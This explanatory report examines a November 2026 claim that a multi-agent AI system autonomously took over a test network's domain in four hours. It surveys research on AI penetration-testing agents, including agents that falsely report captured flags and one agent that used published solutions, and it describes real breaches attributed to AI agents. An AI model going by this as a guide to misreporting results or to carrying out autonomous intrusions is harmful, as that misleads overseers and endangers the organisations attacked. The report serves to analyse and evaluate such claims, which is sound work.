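# The November 2026 report that AI agents took control of a test network's domain in four hours

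## What was reported, by whom, and what domain control means

In November 2026, Ivan Bulavin, the product director of a Russian digital platform, said that a system of several AI agents had taken control of a test network's domain in four hours during a cybersecurity experiment. He said the system had done this independently and had chosen a path the organisers had not planned for.

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing its next action. A domain here is a group of computers and user accounts that an organisation manages from one central directory, not a web address. Controlling it means holding the rights of its highest administrators. The claim, which was made public in two sentences, is serious because attackers who control a real company's domain have power over most of its machines.

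### From RG.ru to Life.ru

The account comes from Life.ru's *Искусственный интеллект научился самостоятельно проводить кибератаки*, a short news item of 9 November 2026 whose headline means "Artificial intelligence has learned to carry out cyberattacks on its own". Life.ru, a Russian news site, condensed Bulavin's remarks from an interview it credits to RG.ru, the website of the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The interview may well have included details that Life.ru left out.

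The item contains no direct quotation from Bulavin, which matters because its meaning depends heavily on individual words. The Russian adverb *samostoyatelno*, "independently", could be his own choice or an editor's. One sentence describes the actor as a system of several AI agents, and the next calls it "the neural network", a looser description than a specialist would normally give. The result and the unforeseen path are clearly attributed to Bulavin. The paragraph after them, which includes a warning that the result does not yet prove superiority over professional hackers, has no attribution, although the whole item reads as a digest of one conversation.

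The headline goes well beyond the text. Bulavin described one system reaching one goal in one artificial network. He also said that AI agents help defenders analyse code and handle vulnerability reports faster, but that people have to check their conclusions because agents can convincingly describe problems that do not exist. The same caution applies to his own test, since an agent's claim to have taken over a domain is weak evidence until someone confirms it. Confirming it is one of the easier tasks in security, because it only requires checking whether an account has administrator rights over the domain. Life.ru's summary contains nothing about how the organisers checked.

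The item ends with a separate case, a real attack on a Russian company in which intruders got into critical systems and stole data within three hours. A hurried reader could confuse the two cases because they are similar in subject and timing. Investigators only presume that AI agents carried out the real attack, whereas Bulavin's test definitely used them, but on an artificial network.

### Bulavin and Standoff 365

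Life.ru does not name the "digital platform" that employs Bulavin. CNews' *ИИ в атаке и защите* (2026), an October 2026 report in a Russian technology outlet, quotes an Ivan Bulavin as product director of the platform Standoff 365 at the security company Positive Technologies. The business daily Kommersant gives him the same title in *Баги от ума*, an article about AI and the hunt for software flaws. So does the programme of one of Standoff 365's own events, which lists him as opening the day's competition. The July 2025 version of the platform's terms of use (Standoff 365, 2025) identifies the company behind it as the joint-stock company Positive Technologies.

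The identification therefore rests on the same name, job title and field appearing within about a month. This is a strong match, because two people in Russia are unlikely to share all three.

It is much less certain whether the test took place on Standoff 365's own equipment. In Life.ru's wording, Bulavin refers to "the organisers of the experiment", which could mean his own colleagues or someone else. The evidence that he meant his colleagues is circumstantial. The October event that CNews covered was an eight-hour online exercise in which companies' security teams investigated past attacks, some of which had, for the first time, been carried out by AI agents. One team won a separate prize for most accurately identifying whether a human hacker or an agent had carried out each attack. The platform therefore had agent-driven attacks available a few weeks before the interview. The Standoff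 team had also tried out four attacking agents at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum in June 2026, though no known source says that this was the test Bulavin meant.

Standoff 365 offers several products in which people attack computer systems with permission. It advertises a community of more than 40,000 "white hat" hackers, who look for weaknesses on behalf of a system's owners. Companies can open a bug bounty programme, which pays these hackers for each flaw they report. They can also train their defenders on simulated networks or enter them in the cyberbattle, an international competition between attackers and defenders that has run for about ten years. Or they can order what the platform calls a cyber stress test, in which hackers try to show that they could cause a disaster the company has defined in advance.

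Bulavin told Kommersant that the bug bounty service had received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, 126% more than in all of 2025, and he attributed the growth mainly to AI tools. The service accepted 4,700 reports in that period, about one for every four it received. Alexander Kolesov, who heads penetration testing at the security firm Innostage, complained to the same newspaper that many submissions describe vulnerabilities that do not exist.

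Bulavin's employer, Positive Technologies, sells defensive software, and AI attacks are often mentioned alongside its products. In the October exercise, the company's AI system for investigating incidents, MaxPatrol O2, took part alongside the human teams, and Bulavin told CNews that this had confirmed that AI can take on intellectual work in defence. Kommersant's *ИИ вооружил хакеров* (2026) included a figure supplied by the company, that attacks on Russian websites using language models had grown fivefold in the third quarter, to 1.7 million cases. An earlier item in the magazine Хакер (Hacker), labelled as a paid advertisement by Positive Technologies, quotes Bulavin on the platform's merits and lists the company's products that defenders could use in the autumn 2025 cyberbattle.

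The statement may still be true. The company runs simulated networks all year round, so it is about as well placed as anyone to stage such a test and recognise a takeover. The caution in Life.ru's summary also suggests that the statement is not purely a sales pitch. But the company gains when customers believe that AI attacks are fast and getting faster, and the only known witness to this result works for it. Readers therefore need more technical detail than they would from a disinterested witness, and so far they have less.

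### Agents, ranges and attack chains

An AI agent works in a loop, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text and stops. To build an agent, developers connect a language model to a program that can carry out certain actions, and give the model a goal. The model writes a request, for instance for a list of the computers that answer on a network. The program carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. This repeats until the model reaches the goal, runs out of time or ends the attempt.

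Eugene Kaspersky, founder of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, describes an agent in much the same way in *Как Евгений Касперский оценивает угрозы от ИИ-агентов*, as a system that receives a goal and then carries out a chain of actions by itself, using whatever tools people have connected to it. He used to argue that language models posed no danger of their own, because a model can't press the red button without access to it. He changed his mind because of agents, which are models that people have connected to buttons.

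Older attack software also carries out long series of actions very quickly, but a programmer has set their order in advance, either directly or through rules. An agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so two runs from the same starting point can go differently. Bulavin described a multi-agent system, in which several agents share or divide a task and pass information to each other.

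A test network for such experiments is usually a cyber range, an artificial network built for practising or testing attack and defence. Some ranges consist of a handful of machines with a known flaw in each, but the Standoff range is much larger. In the cyberbattle, according to the platform Standoff 365, "red teams" attack the infrastructure of an invented state while "blue teams" detect, investigate and respond to the attacks. The range imitates whole industries, with their office systems and industrial equipment, and includes more than 300 technological and business processes by the platform's count. One participant, Yaroslav Shmelev, describes working there among hundreds of hosts, or separate computers on the network.

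The result is impressive if Bulavin's agents worked on a network of that size with live defenders, but much less so if they worked on a dozen machines. Life.ru's phrase, "test computer network", could describe either.

An attack chain is the sequence of stages from an attacker's first access to the attacker's goal. In a company network, a typical chain begins on one badly protected machine. The attackers gain wider rights on that machine, move to others, obtain rights over the domain, find the system they are after and do the damage. Real attacks skip some of these stages and repeat others. In the October exercise, the defending teams worked backwards through such chains and had to establish both the point of entry and the attackers' goal. The test in Bulavin's account appears to end at domain control, two stages before the end of the typical chain, and its starting point is unclear.

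### How a domain works

If a manufacturer with 800 employees and 800 computers kept a separate list on each computer of who may log in, a new employee would need an account on every machine she used, and an employee who left would keep his access until somebody had gone through all the lists. A central directory replaces those lists with one database, which has an entry for every user, computer and group of users. All the machines that have joined the domain rely on it. The most familiar such product in office networks is Microsoft's Active Directory, and specialists tend to use its terms even when they discuss domains in general.

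The directory is stored on servers called domain controllers. A company normally runs at least two, which copy changes to each other, so that people can still log in when one breaks down.

Suppose an accountant at this company types her password to log in to her computer. The computer contacts a domain controller, which checks her details against the directory and issues a digital pass. When she opens the folder with the quarterly accounts, her computer sends a pass to the file server, which accepts it because a domain controller issued it. The file server never handles her password. It looks up which groups she belongs to and opens the folder if one of them has permission.

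Every machine in the domain relies on the controllers to establish who someone is. This is convenient, but it means that anyone who can alter the directory at will can change how every machine in the company identifies people.

Accounts on the network have different rights. The accountant's ordinary account lets her use her own computer, her mail and her department's folders. A local administrator can do almost anything on one computer, such as installing programs, reading every file or turning off the antivirus software, but has no special rights on other computers. In a standard Windows network, a computer that joins the domain automatically adds the domain administrators to its list of local administrators, so each member of that small group is an administrator on all 800 machines. Domain administrators can also reset any employee's password, create new accounts and publish settings that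 the computers fetch and apply. The IT department wants this arrangement because it lets three or four people look after the entire company's computers.

An attacker with the same rights can work just as easily. He can open the accountant's files by resetting her password, adding himself to her group, or logging in to the file server as its administrator. He doesn't need to break into the other 799 computers one at a time, because his rights already cover them. Domain control is valuable to criminals who encrypt a company's files and demand money for the key, because it lets them reach nearly everything at once.

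Defenders usually log in with accounts from the same directory, so an intruder who controls it may be able to lock them out or read their messages as they discuss how to remove him. Changing one stolen password is not enough, because he may have created other accounts or altered permissions where nobody thinks to look. The company then has to work out which parts of its directory it can still trust, and in bad cases it rebuilds the directory from scratch.

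An attacker who controls the domain may still not control every machine. Linux servers, network equipment, cloud services and the devices that control factory machinery often have their own accounts outside the office domain. Careful companies also keep their backups outside it. A large group of companies may run several separate directories, and controlling one does not necessarily give control of the others. How much an attacker gains depends on how much the organisation has tied to its domain, which is unknown for the four-hour test. Taking over five computers with nothing on them would also count as domain control if they made up the whole domain, but it would be a small achievement.

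When security specialists say an attacker has taken control of a domain, they normally mean that the attacker has obtained an account in the top group of administrators, or equivalent power. Bulavin very probably meant the same.

### One laptop, the whole domain, a finished attack

Three situations at the same imaginary manufacturer show how serious domain control is. In the mildest, an intruder controls the accountant's laptop. He can read what is on it and use whatever she can use, which could be serious if she has access to the payroll. But he can't reach the engineers' drawings, and the company can deal with the problem by taking away one laptop and blocking one account. Few people in the field would be surprised to hear that an AI agent had done this much in a test.

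With control of the domain, the intruder can access the company's drawings, payroll and board emails. But when he first gains control, the company may not have lost anything, since no drawings have been stolen and every production line is still running. If the security operations centre, the team that monitors the network and investigates alarms, notices him then, the company faces weeks of expensive cleanup but possibly no lasting loss.

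Copying the drawings to the intruder's own server or stopping the production line is a further step. On Standoff ranges, such an outcome is called a critical event. According to Standoff 365's *STANDOFF CYBERBATTLE RULES*, the red teams' main goal is to trigger as many critical events as possible before the other teams do, though they also earn points for finding vulnerabilities. The examples in the rules include disrupting traffic lights, contaminating water with chlorine and derailing trains.

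An intruder who controls a domain can be close to stealing drawings. He already has the permissions, though he still has to find the right server among many and copy out a large amount of data without setting off an alarm. Controlling an office domain, even for a month, might not bring him any closer to derailing a train, because railway and factory equipment often sits in a separate part of the network with its own accounts. To cause a particular physical accident, he would also have to understand the equipment.

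The platform's prices give a rough idea of how much its customers care about the difference. Positive Technologies offers up to 1 million roubles for a vulnerability in its systems through its bug bounty programme, as listed by Standoff 365. In its stress test, it offers up to 60 million roubles to anyone who demonstrates an event that the company could not tolerate. Hackers in these tests earn money only for attack chains that lead to such an event, so a hacker who reported only domain control would not qualify for payment. The sixty-fold ratio is only a rough guide, because it reflects the damage as well as the difficulty and there is no separate price for a domain.

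Skilled humans often fall short of the last stage as well. Security Magazine reported that at an earlier Standoff competition, the attacking teams together triggered 47 percent of the possible disasters that the organisers had designed into the range.

The real attack in Life.ru's item suggests, by contrast, that attackers may do serious harm without taking the domain first. Positive Technologies investigated it, and CNews' *Positive Technologies впервые расследовала кибератаку, полностью реализованную ИИ-агентами* (2026) relays the findings. The attackers first got in through an internet-facing service, and about three hours later confidential information leaked from critical internal systems. Within hours they had access to more than ten Windows and Linux machines. The CNews account doesn't mention a domain takeover. There may have been one that the company chose not to discuss, but access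 to ten or so machines can be enough if one of them holds the data the attackers want.

Comparing the real attackers' three hours with the four hours Bulavin's agents took means very little. The three hours end with data outside the company, while the four hours end with administrator rights inside a test network. Nobody has published the size of the test network or the point at which the clock started.

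Domain control is therefore serious in itself. It extends a break-in from one computer to the whole organisation, and often leaves an attacker intent on theft or extortion with little more to do. Bulavin's reported remarks do not mention stolen data, stopped equipment or any other critical event, so they do not support calling the four-hour test a completed attack.

### What is public

The table below is based on Life.ru's summary, the fullest account of the test found so far. The RG.ru interview may fill some of the gaps, and the organisers could fill all of them.

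| Point | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Control of the test network's domain | How the organisers confirmed it; whether any critical event followed |
| Time | Four hours | When the clock started and stopped |
| Organisers | They had not provided for the path | Who they were; whether they used a Standoff range |
| Models | Nothing | Which language models ran the agents, and with what tools |
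| Number of agents | "Several" | The exact number and what each one did |
| Size of network | Nothing | How many computers and accounts it had, and how closely it resembled a real company's |
| Starting access | Nothing | Whether the agents began outside the network or already had an account or a machine inside it |
| Active defenders | Nothing | Whether anyone was watching the network or trying to stop the agents |
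| Number of attempts | One success | How many other runs there were, and how they ended |
| Human help | The system acted "independently" | What people prepared beforehand; whether an operator, a person watching the run, corrected the agents |
| Logs | None | The record of the agents' actions, from which outsiders could check the rest |

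## What it means for several agents to work as one system

The agents in a multi-agent system work on one task, and what one learns can change what another does. Life.ru describes the attacker in the four-hour test as a system of several agents. Cooperation may have helped the agents take the domain, but experiments on other test networks suggest that the model and the tools often matter more.

### What counts as several agents

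In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-agent from multi-agent systems by the number of decision loops. They call a system single-agent if one instance of a language model controls a single sequence of observing, planning and acting, no matter how many tools the model has or how often it reviews its own work.

Many copies of one agent working separately are a borderline case. Suppose an organiser starts ten copies on ten identical test networks and reports the one that succeeds. Nothing that one copy discovers helps the others, so this is ten attempts at the task. However, Kim and colleagues count separate agents as a multi-agent system if a final step collects their outputs.

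Sharing progress can make a large difference. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on writing software with proofs of correctness, measured when starting a second copy of a system becomes better than giving the first one more computation. That point came after about 22 calls to the model for agents that worked through the problem in sequence, and after about 1,200 for a team that divided the problem and shared its progress.

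A fixed program that calls a model at set points is further still from a team. A company might write a program that lists the computers on its network, asks a model to summarise the list, checks each computer for missing updates and asks the model for a report. The programmer chose the order of the steps, and the model's output cannot change it.

Actual attack systems often mix these types. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic in which a language model plans an attack and "task agents" carry out the steps. In the standard version, the task agents are ordinary programs without a language model, so the system is one AI agent with very good tools. Yet *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), a review of AI systems for authorised attacks, lists Incalmo among the multi-agent systems.

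*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) describes another ambiguous design, which researchers ran on a test network with a domain and no defenders. One model plans, an "executor" runs its commands and a "validator" compares the results with the success criterion. This could count as three agents or one. If specialists use "agent" this loosely, a product director or a news editor may have done so too.

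### What the parts do, and what they cost

The main reason to use several agents is that a language model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Attacks on networks produce a lot of text. In one run that Singer and colleagues examined, a single agent issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. A detail from the first ten minutes may matter only an hour later, on a different machine, and by then the agent may have lost track of it.

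A coordinator is an agent that keeps the overall plan and hands out subtasks. At the imaginary manufacturer with 800 computers, it might ask one agent to survey the accounts department's machines and another to read the documents on a file server. Each of these agents starts with a nearly empty context and returns a short answer, so the coordinator never reads the 30,000 characters. The agents that receive subtasks are often specialists, with instructions and tools for one kind of work.

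Shared notes hold what the team has established so far. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that without them, what one agent has learned does not automatically reach the agent that takes over. A checker reviews findings before the other agents rely on them. This is especially useful in hacking, because models often report successes they have not had. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-source attack systems on challenges in which a secret string, called a flag, proves a break-in. Eight of them reported an incorrect flag at least once.

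Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Team Up*, built a team with all of these parts. One agent gathers evidence, another forms hypotheses, another picks a plan that fits the budget, and others carry it out. A checker then decides what goes into the permanent notes, which no other agent can write to. In one example run, the team executed 934 commands and collected 982 pieces of evidence. The final review kept 209 of the commands and 198 of the pieces of evidence as support for its conclusions.

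Removing or weakening one part of a system at a time shows how much each part contributes. *NetAgent* (2026) reports such tests on a defensive system that looks for attacks in network traffic. Replacing the system's structured memory with plain notes lowered its score by 36 points on a 100-point scale that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. Giving a much smaller model to the agent that executes the plan barely changed the score, because other parts of the system caught its errors. The choice of model mattered more for the agents that plan and make decisions.

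On the attacking side, *APT-Agent* (2026) reports an 84% success rate over 70 runs for the full system. The rate fell to 71% without the part that corrects errors, 66% without the memory and 54% without either. These large drops are poor evidence that an attack needs several agents, because a developer can also give a single agent a memory and an error-corrector.

Extra agents also use more computation. Kim and colleagues measured an overhead of 58% over a single agent for agents that worked separately, 285% for teams with a coordinator, and 515% for teams with both a coordinator and direct messages between members. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites an Anthropic multi-agent system that used 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent.

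A team can also pass on mistakes. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) gives the example of a summarising agent that leaves out a critical warning, so the agents downstream never see it. Kim and colleagues estimated from their logs that errors multiplied 17.2-fold among separate agents and 4.4-fold where a coordinator reviewed the work. Those figures reflect wasted effort more than failure, since teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

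### One agent against a team in security tests

Teams of hacking agents date back to at least 2024, when Zhu and colleagues showed that a hierarchy of agents could exploit previously unknown flaws. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and the later ARTEMIS study, in which a multi-agent system outperformed most of the human testers on a university network. It also reports its own direct comparison, run on a commercial practice network of 15 machines with 27 flags and no active defenders.

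The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 in three arrangements, with the same tools and about eight hours for each. A single agent captured 14 flags. A lead agent that could start helpers, each with its own isolated context, also captured 14. A team of agents that could exchange messages captured 19, but they threw out five because an agent had found published solutions, which left 14. With the older Opus 4.5, the best results were eight flags for a single agent and six for a lead agent with isolated helpers.

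This comparison is the closest to the four-hour test, because the network had domain controllers and the agents had to move from machine to machine. It is also small. The researchers report the best result for each arrangement, so a team that is more reliable on average could still have tied. They chose the team for later tests against defenders, reasoning that it could coordinate across different parts of a network.

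The best evidence for teams comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared their team of agents with a single agent on 25 tasks from a 2021 hacking competition. They tested four models, gave the team and the single agent the same tools, and ran each task five times. With GPT-5, the average success rate rose from about 10% to 45%, and the gains with the other models were similar. On one task that involved corrupting a program's memory, the rate rose from 20% to 80%.

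These gains are large enough to take seriously, but the team kept its notes from one run to the next. On tasks that required taking a program apart to see how it works, the team solved almost nothing in the first run and about 80% by the fifth. A single agent with notes from its own earlier attempts might have improved as well. Oddly, some of the single agent's average times exceed the one-hour limit that was supposed to end every run, in one case by 26 minutes. The tasks also did not require the agents to move through a network, which is most of the work in taking over a domain.

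Peng and colleagues ran their 13 attack systems on one model, DeepSeek v3.2. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading the logs. Three single-agent designs finished in the top six on easy and medium tasks. Two general-purpose coding assistants with simple instructions, which the researchers included only as a baseline, beat most of the specialised systems. Multi-agent teams had an advantage on hard tasks, where most of them used fewer tokens per call because each agent kept only its own part of the context.

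The largest improvement in any of these studies came from better tools. Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 hosts, with no defenders, and gave each system five attempts per network, each lasting up to 75 minutes. A system succeeded on a network if at least one attempt reached an important machine or data store. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks when it used Incalmo, but on only three when it had to write its own commands, even with instructions that an expert had helped to prepare.

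The researchers then removed parts of Incalmo. Without its high-level tasks, such as "scan this network", the planning model had to choose among 19 smaller operations. Each of the ten models tested this way failed on all ten networks in that trial. Without the services that record the state of the network and suggest routes through it, the system succeeded on one to five fewer networks out of ten, depending on the model.

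The researchers also replaced the task programs with agents that ran on language models, which made Incalmo a multi-agent system in the strict sense. It then succeeded on none of three networks, but it succeeded on all three when they replaced only the program for moving between machines. In this experiment, reliable programs helped more than additional agents. A similar team of agents might do far better now, because the researchers limited each agent to ten steps per task to save money and used models much weaker than the best of November 2026.

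Studies outside security also find little benefit on average. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement with matched computation, and teams did 0.3% worse than single agents overall. The results varied widely. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better on financial analysis, where agents can study different documents at the same time, while separate agents did 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depends on the one before. An attack on a domain involves both kinds of work, since agents can examine many machines at once but must obtain an administrator's rights before using them.

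Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for hacking, using a team of agents helps less as models get stronger.

### Did cooperation make the takeover possible?

Several assumptions are needed to conclude from the report that several agents took the domain that cooperation made it possible. The most basic is that there were several AI agents, and the evidence for this is Bulavin's account, as reported by Life.ru. No public source names the models the agents ran on or describes how they were arranged.

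Describing the agents as one system also assumes that they used each other's findings. If they worked separately and one happened to succeed, the success did not come from cooperation. Checking the logs would quickly settle this, because they would show whether an agent acted on something that only another agent had learned.

A bigger assumption is that a single agent would have failed or succeeded much less often. This is probably false on a small network. In a test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a single agent running on Opus 4.5 took over the domain of a two-machine practice network in 77 minutes. The assumption is more plausible on a network with hundreds of hosts, but the size of Bulavin's network is unknown.

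Even if a single agent would have failed, the team counts as one system only if its advantage came from dividing the work and sharing the results. The advantage could instead have come from extra computation, a checker or better notes, all of which a single agent can have. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that extra computation explains many of the reported gains from teams. They found that single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same number of tokens to think with. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a single agent tied at 73.9% with a team of planner, executor and checker, even when the team had two to three times the computation.

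A sceptic can therefore attribute the takeover to a strong model or good tools. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised a single agent's best result from eight flags to 14, while adding agents to the newer model produced no verified gain. Technical faults cut short eight of the older model's ten runs, so the effect of the model is less certain. The evidence for the effect of tools is stronger, because in Singer and colleagues' experiment they raised the result from three networks to 37 with the same model.

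The best argument for cooperation is that four hours is a long time for one agent to work within a single context window. Tran and Kiela assume that a single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, and they expect teams to catch up when it doesn't. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) turns this into a mathematical model, in which dividing a task helps once the errors from an overloaded context do more harm than the errors from handing work over. A long attack on a large network could well be past that point. It is therefore reasonable to guess that cooperation helped in the four-hour test, but one successful run by a team can't confirm it.

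To test fairly whether working as a team helped, the organisers would reset the network and run the same model, with the same tools and starting access, as a team, as a single agent and as several separate copies. *PACE* (2026), which gathers results from many of these comparisons, recommends finding the best that a single agent can do before crediting a team, and giving both sides any checker that either one uses. These precautions matter because teams came out ahead in only 24% of 360 comparisons with single agents that were allowed repeated tries.

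The organisers would also have to decide what counts as equal. Four agents working in parallel for four hours do up to 16 agent-hours of work, so a single agent with the same four hours gets a quarter of the computation. Suppose the team took the domain in 16 of 20 runs, and a single agent given 16 hours per run took it in five of 20. Cooperation would then be the most likely explanation, and the organisers could remove the coordinator or the specialists to find out which part mattered. If the single agent also succeeded 16 times but needed most of the 16 hours, the additional agents would have sped up an attack that one agent could already carry out.

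## How independent the agents were

According to Life.ru's summary, the agents took the domain "independently". This could mean just that nobody typed commands for them during the four hours, or also that they had no help choosing what to attack, finding tools or recovering from mistakes. The difference determines how much skill an attacker would still need to get the same result.

### Six decisions

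People who run an attacking agent can make six decisions themselves or leave them to the agent: what the goal is, what access it starts with, which tools it uses, what it does next, how it corrects mistakes and when it stops. An agent can be independent in only some of these decisions.

In a test, people almost always set the goal. If the organisers told Bulavin's agents to take over the domain, they had picked the target and defined success. Real attackers sometimes leave more decisions to the agents. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes a hacker who gave AI agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into sites belonging to over 100 companies, typically after about 23 hours of work on each. The hacker still chose the type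 of target, online shops in four countries, and outlined some preferred methods.

The agents' starting access is easy to overlook because people usually set it before the run begins. At the imaginary manufacturer, agents that start with the accountant's password skip the break-in and may then do everything else alone. An organiser could truthfully call the agents independent in that run, and also in a much harder one that began outside the network. It is unclear from Life.ru's item which kind of run Bulavin's test resembled.

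An agent's tools can also contain a lot of human help that is easy to overlook. The people who wrote Incalmo, the toolset in Singer and colleagues' experiment, made no decisions during the runs, but they had already built much of their knowledge about attacks into the toolset. An agent that has to find or write its own tools is more independent, even if it does worse.

Choosing the next step is closest to what most people mean by autonomy, and an agent can do this even when a person runs the commands. An old-fashioned scanning program, by contrast, can run all night unattended but makes almost no decisions. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace et al., 2026) tested an older version of PentestGPT, a program in which language models plan an authorised attack. A person ran every command the models proposed and returned the full output, including errors, but did not choose actions, correct the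 models or change the plan, so the models made every decision about how to attack.

Corrections are harder to count, because a very short one can keep a run from failing. Suppose an agent has spent 40 minutes on a server that leads nowhere, and the operator types "try the other one". Those four words would be a tiny share of the log, but without them the agent might never have reached the domain.

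An agent also has to recognise when an approach won't work and when it has finished. If it wrongly reports success, an operator may need to tell it to carry on. If a person ended the four-hour run, the agents may not have recognised that they had succeeded.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, combined such questions into a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels of automation for cars. At Level 2, a model helps with the plan and a person carries out the attack. A Level 3 system completes whole attack sequences in well-defined situations but needs people for unusual cases. A Level 4 system also suggests repairs and needs very little help. A Level 5 system would handle every security task in all conditions without people, and Mayoral-Vilches wrote that none existed. He placed the leading systems of June 2025 at Levels 3 and 4, but that judgement is too old to be a good guide to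 current systems.

A single level can't show the answers to six separate questions, though. Higher levels partly reflect a wider range of tasks, so agents that took over a domain without any help could still be rated Level 3 because they don't repair anything.

Mayoral-Vilches also counts people as part of the system if they could veto something, even after the fact. His main example is XBOW, an AI system that topped a leaderboard at the bug bounty company HackerOne. Its developers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. The objection is fair for a product that is supposed to deliver finished reports. It would be too strict for the four-hour test if the organisers only checked afterwards that the takeover was real, since that check could not have helped the agents. An operator who could step in during the run would be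 a more serious concern, even if they never did so in the reported run, because they might have stopped and discarded other runs that were going badly.

Agents in this research normally work without approval for each step. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 attacking systems at Level 3 on its own scale, meaning high autonomy, and notes that such agents often work inside isolated test environments. If Bulavin meant only that the agents didn't need approval for each step, his claim is unsurprising and probably true. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure the tasks a system can complete. Benchmark scores alone don't show how much help the system had.

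### The June 2026 experiment

Positive Technologies has described a similar trial in more detail. At the St Petersburg International Economic Forum in June 2026, the company's stand hosted what it called a cyberbattle of artificial intelligences. *Territory of Innovation*, a report from the exhibition in Uzbekistan's national news agency, UzA, describes a cyber range with digital copies of real companies' industries and infrastructure. An "autonomous AI agent" attacked an oil and gas business on the range. It had to find vulnerabilities, move along the attack chain and trigger a critical scenario. Meanwhile, a defending agent investigated the incident, reconstructed the attack and identified the weak point.

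The company gave a different account in August, reported in CNews' *На онлайн-полигоне Standoff Defend можно будет отрабатывать защиту от управляемых ИИ-атак* ("Defence against controlled AI attacks can be practised on the Standoff Defend online range"). In it, the organisers told four attacking agents to bring about critical events in a network resembling a corporate one. The news site SecurityLab, which covered the same announcement on 6 August, adds that the Standoff team ran the experiment during the battle at the forum.

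The agents automated much of the work and completed whole attack chains, from first access to final goal. But at some stages they got stuck, chose a poor route or needed an operator to correct them. The company concluded that such systems could not yet be called autonomous.

The announcement does not make clear whether the agents completed any chain without a correction. They may have finished some runs alone and needed help in others, or an operator may have helped at least once in every successful run, in which case "complete chains" describes what people and agents achieved together. Readers cannot tell which happened because the company did not publish the number of runs, the number of critical events, how long the agents took or how often the operator stepped in. It also did not name the models.

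It is also unclear why the attacker was described as one agent in June and four in August. A reporter at an exhibition stand could easily have mistaken a four-agent system for a single agent, especially if a screen showed only one attacker. Or the stand might have shown a simplified version of the experiment. Either way, the attacker was called "autonomous" in June, and two months later the company rejected that word for such systems.

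*A Survey on Agentic Security* lists planning errors and lost context as the main ways in which attacking agents fail, and an agent with either problem could well get stuck or take a bad route. Oleg Arkhangelsky, who heads products at the Standoff cyber range, told CNews that attacking agents could already get through complicated attack chains but could not yet work reliably without a person. For that reason, he said, his team had not simply connected a model to the range and called the result an autonomous attack.

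The team built a new version of Standoff Defend, an online range where security operations centres practise. In its controlled AI attacks, several agents divide up the attacker's work. They survey the network, choose tools, look for a way through and move towards a critical event. A Standoff expert watches and corrects them when necessary. The company was testing this version in August and planned to release it in the last quarter of 2026.

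The older exercises on this range imitate the methods of real hacking groups. Experts design them in advance, so when a team repeats one, the traces change but the general course of the attack stays the same. When agents carry out the attack, its course can change too, so the defenders can't rely on a known sequence of steps. The company is keeping the older exercises alongside the new ones.

The expert is there so that an exercise can continue after a model makes a mistake. This makes sense for paying customers, whose analysts would otherwise have to wait while an agent was stuck. The expert's presence also suggests that the agents failed often enough for the company to plan for it, although even occasional failures might justify a supervisor.

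The company benefits commercially if AI attacks seem formidable, so its admission that agents still need help is fairly credible. But the admission also helps the company a little, because it gives customers a reason to want a Standoff expert involved.

### From August to November

Three months after this announcement, Life.ru reported Bulavin's claim that agents had taken control of a domain independently. He and Arkhangelsky both work on Standoff products, so they probably know about each other's tests. Their statements can be reconciled in several ways.

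Bulavin may have been describing a different test. In June the agents had to bring about critical events, whereas his account ends at domain control, which comes earlier in a typical attack chain. A shorter task gives agents fewer opportunities to get stuck. Or both men may have been talking about the same experiment. According to the August announcement, the trouble came at "some stages", so the agents could have taken the domain without help and needed the operator later, before the critical event.

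The system may also have improved in the five months between the forum and the interview. The team had time to install a newer model or fix the places where the agents kept getting stuck. Some models could already complete a simulated attack alone. In April 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated network without human intervention, although the institute stressed that the networks were small and weakly defended. It is not publicly known whether the Standoff team used models that strong, in June or later.

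Looser wording would also explain the difference. The August announcement used the Russian adjective *avtonomny*, "autonomous", which engineers use for systems that can be left to run on their own. Life.ru used the adverb *samostoyatelno*, an everyday word that can also describe a child doing her homework without her parents' help. A team whose agents need help in most runs could fairly say that they completed one run *samostoyatelno*. That would be consistent with Arkhangelsky's complaint that agents could not do so reliably. The adverb may not be Bulavin's own.

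These explanations can all be true, for instance if a newer system completed one run of a shorter task without help. The public record isn't enough to tell which of them apply, but the date of Bulavin's test and the number of messages an operator sent during it probably would be.

### Real intrusions

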